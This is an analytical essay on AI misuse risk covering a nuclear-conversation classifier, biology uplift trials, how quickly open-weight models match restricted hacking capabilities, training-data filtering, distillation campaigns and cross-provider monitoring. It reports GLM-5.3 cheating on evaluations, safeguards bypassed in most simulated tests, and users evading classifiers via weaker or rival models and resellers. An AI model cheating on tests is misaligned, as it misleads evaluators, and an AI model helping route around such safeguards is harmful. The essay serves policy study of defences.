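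According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude, the company's model, for dangerous answers. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. By August 2025 the company was running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

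In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the total were exactly 300, about 220 prompts would have been concerning and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

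Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. In real traffic, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless, a much lower rate could still mean that most alarms are false. If 100 out of a million such conversations were concerning, a classifier that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

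Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was in use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The company says the classifier also caught concerning content, but the example it gives involves its own testers, who didn't know the classifier was running. This is a fair test of whether the classifier works on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't show that the classifier has stopped anyone who could have built a weapon.

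So the classifier's existence doesn't contradict the claim about material. Once the NNSA had supplied its list, adding one more filter probably took little work, and a flagged account could alert investigators to someone who is also looking for material. The classifier may be more useful against states than against terrorists. A government that already has enriched uranium has passed the hardest stage, so help with the remaining work could save it time. But it could also use its own model or an open-weight one, which Anthropic's classifier can't monitor.

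OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risk has been less consistent. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put nuclear and radiological risks in a research category, for dangers that didn't yet meet its criteria for closer tracking. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* included nuclear weapons among its key risks. OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements in places such as California and the European Union, so the change may reflect the law more than new evidence that models help people make nuclear weapons.

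The Frontier Model Forum suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. That advice makes sense for a field with guarded sites, but it offers little help with biology, where many of the necessary supplies are sold openly and an attacker's lack of skill may be the strongest remaining barrier.

### Whether AI can teach the missing skill

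The newest trials suggest that AI is better at supplying knowledge than practical skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the largest trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), models helped novices grow cells but did not clearly improve their overall performance. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

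This is only partly reassuring, since the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better instruction. Skill might also be less of an obstacle than people assume. In a 2024 pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people, those with a model did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. The group was tiny and the procedures were basic, so the result is weak evidence about harder work.

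Improving written tests won't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* favours a virology test on practical laboratory problems over broader multiple-choice exams because it targets tacit knowledge. But someone can explain why an experiment failed and still be unable to carry it out.

A more decisive trial would have novices attempt a long, harmless procedure that requires the same skills as dangerous work. One group would have only the internet, another would also have a current model without safeguards, and a third would have an experienced teacher in person. If the model group succeeded about as often as the teacher group, and both did far better than the internet-only group, lack of skill would no longer offer much protection. If only the teacher made a large difference, tacit knowledge would still be a barrier that the model couldn't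 remove.

If 5% of novices succeeded with the internet alone, the trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Researchers would also need to repeat it with people who have some laboratory training, because those people have less to learn and may be the first a model could help past the remaining obstacles.

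## How soon others match a restricted capability

If a model supplies part of what an attacker lacks, restricting it helps only until someone else offers an unrestricted equivalent. That equivalent is most likely to be an open-weight model, so researchers have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Recent estimates range from about two months to about ten, largely because researchers measure the gap in different ways.

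### Two months or ten

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). He measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, a combined measure published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

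The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until an open-weight developer releases a better model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out. For earlier releases, Raschka found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

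A release-day lag can understate how long a particular ability stayed scarce. Suppose closed models reach level 1 in January, level 2 in March and level 3 in May, and the first open-weight model to reach level 1 is released in July at level 3. Its lag is two months, because it matches the closed model from May. But anyone who needed only level 1 from an open-weight model waited six months, which is the relevant figure when the target is a fixed capability.

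Epoch AI used a different method and found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The open-weight model counts as matching if it wins in at least 5% of comparisons that allow for random error in the scores. If it must have the higher score outright, the average gap rises to six months. Under the 5% rule, noisier test data also makes the gap look smaller, because it is harder to show that the closed model is better.

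In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap at three months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over only five months.

Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to misuse, because an attacker's problem is unlikely to resemble a published test question. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so a capability often exists before the public release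 from which the gap is measured.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation organisation METR to compare closed and open-weight models by the length of task they can finish, measured by how long the task takes a person. Closed models can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open-weight models lag by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Mozilla found that the length doubles faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months.

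Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026) drew a line through the gaps on one index that reached zero on the date in the title. The post was partly a joke, and it also showed that the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that any fixed set of benchmarks misleads over time, because old tests become too easy to separate the leaders and new ones are too hard for older models.

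### Why catching up gets cheaper

The gap stays short partly because reaching a given score takes less and less computing power. In the data Epoch AI published with its May estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126 on Epoch's index and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released 21 months later, scored 133 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many. This implies that the computation needed for a given score halved at least every eight months or so. Eight months was the slower of the two rates used earlier to illustrate the halving formula.

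More recent pairs look more dramatic but are less certain. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 about six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated computation. Epoch labels its computation estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The comparison also leaves out any computation that went into other models whose outputs a developer used for training.

Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were all leading open-weight models when they appeared. Epoch estimates that each took less than 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so all three fall below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. A regulator who watched only training runs above that threshold would have missed models that outscore GPT-4 by about 20 points.

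Downloading a leading model is also easier than running it. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. So a model with a given ability might be available to download after four or five months, and one that runs on a home computer might follow some months later. A terrorist group with money could rent hardware to run the larger model instead of waiting for the smaller one.

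### The gap in hacking ability

General scores are a rough guide to any one danger, and researchers have tracked hacking most closely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short exercises and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

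The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the other test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with a newer closed model until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

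Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A full run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with a closed model. The extra attempts help if failures are partly due to chance, but not if the model lacks the skill for a particular step.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, broadly agreed, judging that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using an index that combines many hacking benchmarks.

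Cheating can distort such scores. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but broke the test's instructions in other evaluations, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that cheats may still be dangerous, since attackers aren't bound by the test's rules, but its score no longer measures the skill the test was designed to measure.

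### Mythos Preview, from restriction to open equivalent

We can't tell from an average lag how long a sudden jump in capability will stay exclusive. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave only selected defenders access, so they could run the model on important software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

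Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to take control. It combined roughly 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. On these, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

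Part of the dispute came from confusion over versions. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that defenders received in April was much stronger, but several popular tests were too easy to show the difference.

The seven months is how far the model was ahead of the old trend line, not a forecast of how long rivals would need to match it. If closed models had stayed on that trend, one would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. Open-weight models would have followed four to seven months later, in the spring or early summer of 2027, but they arrived much sooner.

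| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, close to the early version of Mythos Preview | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5, modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview | 63 |
| August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete exploits | 116 to 146 |
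| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

How long the exclusivity lasted depends on which model counts as a match. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had its own restriction to justify, so its comparison of safeguards calls for some caution.

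Two models can have the same kind of ability without scoring equally well. Counting Barry's lag of six or seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August would put that model at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is firmer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the older ones. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so on this evidence a model at the level Anthropic restricted in April was available to download within seven months.

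By that measure, AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged Mythos 5 by 148 days, more than twice the 64 days that Raschka found for the same open-weight model on general ability. In this case, a government that used the general index to judge the risk of hacking would have underestimated how long it had to prepare.

The restriction does not account for the whole delay, because open-weight developers would have needed time to catch up even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone with model safeguards in place. During the months when no open-weight model was as good, the restriction added protection against customers who might have got past those safeguards.

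### What defenders fixed in the meantime

Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the newest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

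It is unclear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Defenders suddenly had a lot of money to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. If the ability to find flaws was always more common than the ability to exploit them, restricting the model protected defenders mainly by slowing exploitation.

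By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only about a seventh of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That share presumably rose before GLM-5.3 appeared in August, but the 10,000 discoveries and the rise in recorded vulnerabilities don't measure how many users had installed a fix by then.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers until users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines this gap in Firefox, where Mozilla publishes repairs to the code before users receive them. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from the published repairs and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

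A head start in finding flaws is less useful if repairs reach users slowly. Software companies can shorten the time between a repair becoming public and users receiving it by sending updates sooner, or by keeping the repair private until the update is ready. Keeping it private is harder for projects that do all their work in public.

The autumn gave some idea of what the end of the buffer might look like. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people in the field called "Black October". Lambert took the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet. We can't tell from the disclosures how many flaws attackers found first, or whether they used open-weight models to find them. It is too early to conclude that Project Glasswing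 either succeeded or ran out of time.

### Removing the knowledge from the model

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first try to make the model less dangerous. Since fine-tuning easily removes refusals, a more ambitious approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

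The version that AISI tested against Mythos 5 was the one Moonshot had released, so the model matched the best closed hacking model of June on three ranges even after the removal. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that understands how a program manages memory can often work out how to misuse it, and no developer would remove that understanding from a product it sells to programmers. People who download the weights can also train the model on the missing material, much of which is available online.

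Biology may suit the method better, since more of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific facts that a model can't easily work out from general principles. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then a classifier checked the documents that contained them. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the others on everything else.

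The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, but the filtered models remained resistant. Protections added after training failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

A determined group would still need little computing power for such an attack. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so this attack would need 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in about nine hours. A larger model would need more, but an attacker's main obstacle would be assembling the right text and knowing how to train on it.

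The filtered models could also use the missing facts when the researchers put them in the prompt. A user who has the relevant papers can supply the facts, and a model connected to a search engine can look them up. Filtering therefore protects best against a novice who doesn't know what to ask for, when the facts are also hard to find. It does little against someone who has the documents and wants help understanding them.

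The experiments used models that are small by current standards, and a more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed. Filtering delays the spread of an ability only if every developer near the frontier does it. Still, filtering is one of the few protections that stay with the weights after release, and it could delay that spread by useful months in biology, where defences take longest to build.

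### Separate discoveries in cryptography

Rivals can also match a capability without anyone publishing a model. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

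The statement establishes that two developers reached this kind of result within "recent months" of each other. It doesn't establish that they found the same weaknesses. The developers are withholding the exact dates, so the statement doesn't show whether one company was a week or half a year ahead.

If two developers' models found the same weakness, a third developer with a similar model would probably find it too, and keeping it secret would gain little time. If they found different weaknesses, each might stay secret for longer, but there would probably be many more to find. Defenders would then have less reason to assume that an adversary knew only about the ones they were repairing.

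Biologists use a method for estimating the size of an animal population that would help here. They catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second group and count how many carry a mark. Applied to weaknesses, the estimate is:

**total findable weaknesses ≈ (number A found × number B found) ÷ number both found**

If one company had found four and the other five, with four in common, the estimated total would be five, and nearly all would be known. With only one in common, the estimate would be 20. The method assumes the two searches were independent. Models trained on much the same mathematics would tend to find the same things, which would make the estimate too low. Even so, the government presumably knows the overlap and could use it to judge how urgent repairs are.

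The two companies are acting as if others will catch up. They point out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they have moved the deadline for replacing their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The new standards use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in hacking. If the same lag applies to these unreleased models, seven months would end around the companies' own deadline, and many organisations will take longer than the companies to replace their systems. The comparison is loose, because the companies' models were ahead of any that AISI could have used as a starting point.

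Replacing cryptography may also come too late to protect some data. If the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who has already copied encrypted messages could read them after rediscovering the attack, even if the owner has since replaced the encryption.

### How to measure the delay properly

A better approach would measure an ability that matters rather than a model's overall score. For example, testers could test whether a model completes a particular 32-step network attack in at least half of ten attempts for less than $1,000. They would set these criteria in advance, keep the test private so that no developer could train on it, and read the records of successful runs to check that the model hadn't cheated.

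For each ability, the testers would then record when a developer first had it internally, when selected users got it, when the public could use it through hosted access, when someone could download it, and when it ran on a home computer. They should test open-weight models with their refusals removed and any filtered knowledge supplied in the prompt, since an attacker would do both. The time from internal access to download is the combined delay from secrecy and catching up, and the time from selected users' access to download is the head start that selected defenders get.

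A single case such as Mythos Preview isn't enough to estimate the average delay reliably. If the delays for different abilities typically varied by three months around their mean, testers would need about 35 abilities to estimate the mean to within a month, and more if the same few model releases ended many of the delays at once. They would also have to include abilities that no open-weight model has matched yet, recording each delay as at least the time elapsed so far. Leaving them out would make the average look too short, because the abilities that are hardest to copy would be missing.

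Biology would need its own series of measurements, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. That series would have to use laboratory trials rather than written exams. The starting date is the hardest part to obtain in any field, because only developers know when an unreleased model first passed a dangerous threshold. The measurement would therefore depend on developers giving outside testers access before release, and on someone keeping a record of the dates even when the results stay secret.

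## What gets out through a restricted model and who can detect it

Some developers may catch up with a restricted model partly by training their own models on its answers. The restricted model's weights can stay on the company's servers while this happens, and the company may see only a large number of customers who use the model heavily.

### Losses that leave nothing missing

If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the owner has 8 kg less, although the accounts of a large plant may be too imprecise to show it. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so no stocktaking, however precise, could reveal the theft. An answer from a hosted model is even harder to recognise as a loss, because the company's business is giving answers to customers.

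Nuclear inspectors also have more time to act, because stolen plutonium takes time to turn into weapon parts, whereas a model's answer is useful immediately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer of an unauthorised reseller who had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic doesn't allege that this scientist or the others it describes intended harm. It banned the accounts it investigated, but a ban doesn't recover drafts that Claude has already finished.

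### Logs, bans and repairs

The provider of a hosted model has logs, account checks and classifiers, and it can close an account partway through a project. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the company's stronger models, so the researcher had used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

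The provider can repair a safeguard after releasing the model. Anthropic, for example, strengthened its classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 and added further protection for the model's reasoning with Fable 5.1. A country that exports enriched uranium can refuse further shipments, but it can't lower the enrichment of uranium it has already delivered.

These powers depend on knowing who is using an account. Criminals who broke into several companies stole API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have reached the provider under the victim's name. Some customers also have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests. These agreements protect confidential work but leave investigators with less to examine.

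Both problems arose with a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. That one request led investigators to the platform, and Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May. The operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements. The delay and expense of opening new accounts may discourage a casual user but not a business.

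### Selling electricity and keeping the fuel

An AI company that offers hosted access sells a model's answers and keeps the weights, a little like a reactor operator who sells electricity and keeps the fuel on site. Electricity customers cannot extract plutonium from what they buy, but a model's answers can themselves be harmful, so guarding the weights is not enough.

Filters exist to catch answers that are dangerous in themselves, but ordinary answers can also be used to train another model, which then acquires some of the same abilities. This is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and a competitor can distill another company's model from answers it collects as a customer.

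Filters are a poor defence against distillation because the answers used for training don't have to be about anything dangerous. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the training answers contained little about either subject. The company attributes this to the distilled model picking up general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task. The original model's safeguards don't transfer, so a provider could refuse every dangerous question and still help someone build a model that answers them.

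The electricity comparison fails on this point, though distillation also yields much less than stealing the weights would. The student's developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which is one of the company's reasons for supporting export controls. A terrorist group could hardly run such a programme, but it would benefit if a company distilled a model and then published the weights, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do with their models.

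### The campaigns that Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. By September Anthropic had attributed much larger campaigns to Chinese developers. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the length of each period.

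| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 during one ten-day period |
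| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

Investigators noticed the earlier campaigns because huge numbers of similar requests concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as programming. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Some accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies reported seeing the same actors. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

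Looking at accounts one by one would have revealed much less. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic gave US lawmakers an earlier count of Alibaba's campaign, 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily need for ordinary work.

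The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count took place after 1 May, at least 122 million in the second count were not in the first. If the first count was complete, Alibaba's operators sent those 122 million in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Otherwise, the first count omitted a large part of the campaign. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

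Strong safeguards on one model can also lead a distiller to use another company's model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems and eventually gave up. According to Anthropic, Z.ai employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards worked as Anthropic intended, but GLM-5.3 could still build complete exploits when it was released. It is unknown how much of that ability came from distillation.

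### What the accused companies and the Chinese government say

The companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

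After US officials said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, the most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He pointed out that Fable "went public on July 1" and that K3 followed on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations political and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's dates make it unlikely that Fable's answers shaped most of K3's training. They don't rule out a smaller contribution near the end, and Fable had also been available briefly in June.

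China's government has defended the companies more forcefully. Its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The dispute grew in September, when the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies, called distillation the core of their development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and described distillation as a neutral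 technique that developers use everywhere, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

Outsiders can do little to check either side's claims. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its counts come from its own logs. The advisory also says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. That error doesn't make the rest false, and Anthropic is unlikely to have imagined traffic on this scale.

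The American case is weaker on how much the distillation achieved. A count of exchanges measures how hard a company tried but doesn't show what it gained. A developer could settle the question by training two copies of the same model, one with the collected answers and one without, and comparing them. For counterterrorism, how much distillation achieves matters more than whether it counts as theft.

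### Answers that add up

Detecting distillation is easier than detecting a terrorist because a distiller needs answers in bulk. Someone planning an attack may need only a few, and could collect them using different accounts, different companies' models and public sources. Each answer might look harmless on its own, and no provider would see them all.

Anthropic's report describes a fraud that divided its work among several models. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a smaller model from another provider suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to take part, and a third model produced profile pictures. Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. The life-science platform was more worrying. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the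 platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, so Anthropic would have seen the harmless part of a project and the competitor would have seen the rest.

Open-weight models leave a larger gap in detection because, as Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, nobody records what users ask a model running on their own hardware.

Nuclear accounting is better at tracking material spread over several sites. One plant's shipment is another plant's receipt, so an inspectorate with access to both sets of books can compare them. Missing amounts can also be added together, so 4 kg of plutonium missing from each of two plants makes 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Two partial answers from AI models can't be added this way, because they may repeat each other, or each may be useless without the other. AI also has no inspectorate that could collect the records, and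 Pan and Cheng note that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor the models that terrorists might use.

Cloud computing has a similar problem. Ansari found that each provider's records cover only the use of its own services, and that a customer whom one company turns away can divide the work among several others.

Providers could fill part of the gap by sharing information. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models. This should work well against a network that reuses payment details or servers across companies. It works less well against someone who opens unconnected accounts and asks each model for something different, because detecting that would require comparing the conversations themselves.

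Conversations are much harder to share. The ones that Chinese developers relayed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, and a pool of everyone's requests would be a tempting target for spies. Providers could instead share only the identities of customers whose requests their biology classifiers had blocked, so that other providers could look more closely at those customers. This approach would miss anyone who used a false identity, and it could put an honest virologist under suspicion at every provider.

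Even a complete record might not show what a project was for. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the others could have led to either a medicine or a weapon. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in such work, and that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting means assessing the users rather than their requests, and nuclear sites and high-security laboratories also put much of their effort into assessing people.

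### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model without having to collect answers or train anything. RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could keep out. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for roughly the third level, which Belfield found no AI company had reached in 2024.

The levels describe a company's defences, so even a high rating wouldn't show that the company still had the only copy. A plutonium store has guards too, but it also keeps accounts of its material, which may reveal a theft the guards missed. The closest an AI company can come to this is to monitor how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If those machines could send out no more than 1 megabyte a second, enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. That would give the company time to notice, but a busier service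 would need a higher limit, and an insider might carry the weights out on a drive.

If nobody notices the copying, the company may learn of the theft only when the model turns up somewhere else. A business that stole a model would probably want to sell access to it, which could expose the theft, while a terrorist group would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### How to tell whether monitoring works

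The numbers that companies publish can't measure how much abuse gets through a restricted model, because they leave out cases that nobody detected. If Anthropic bans twice as many accounts next year, it may have become better at finding abuse, or there may be more abuse to find.

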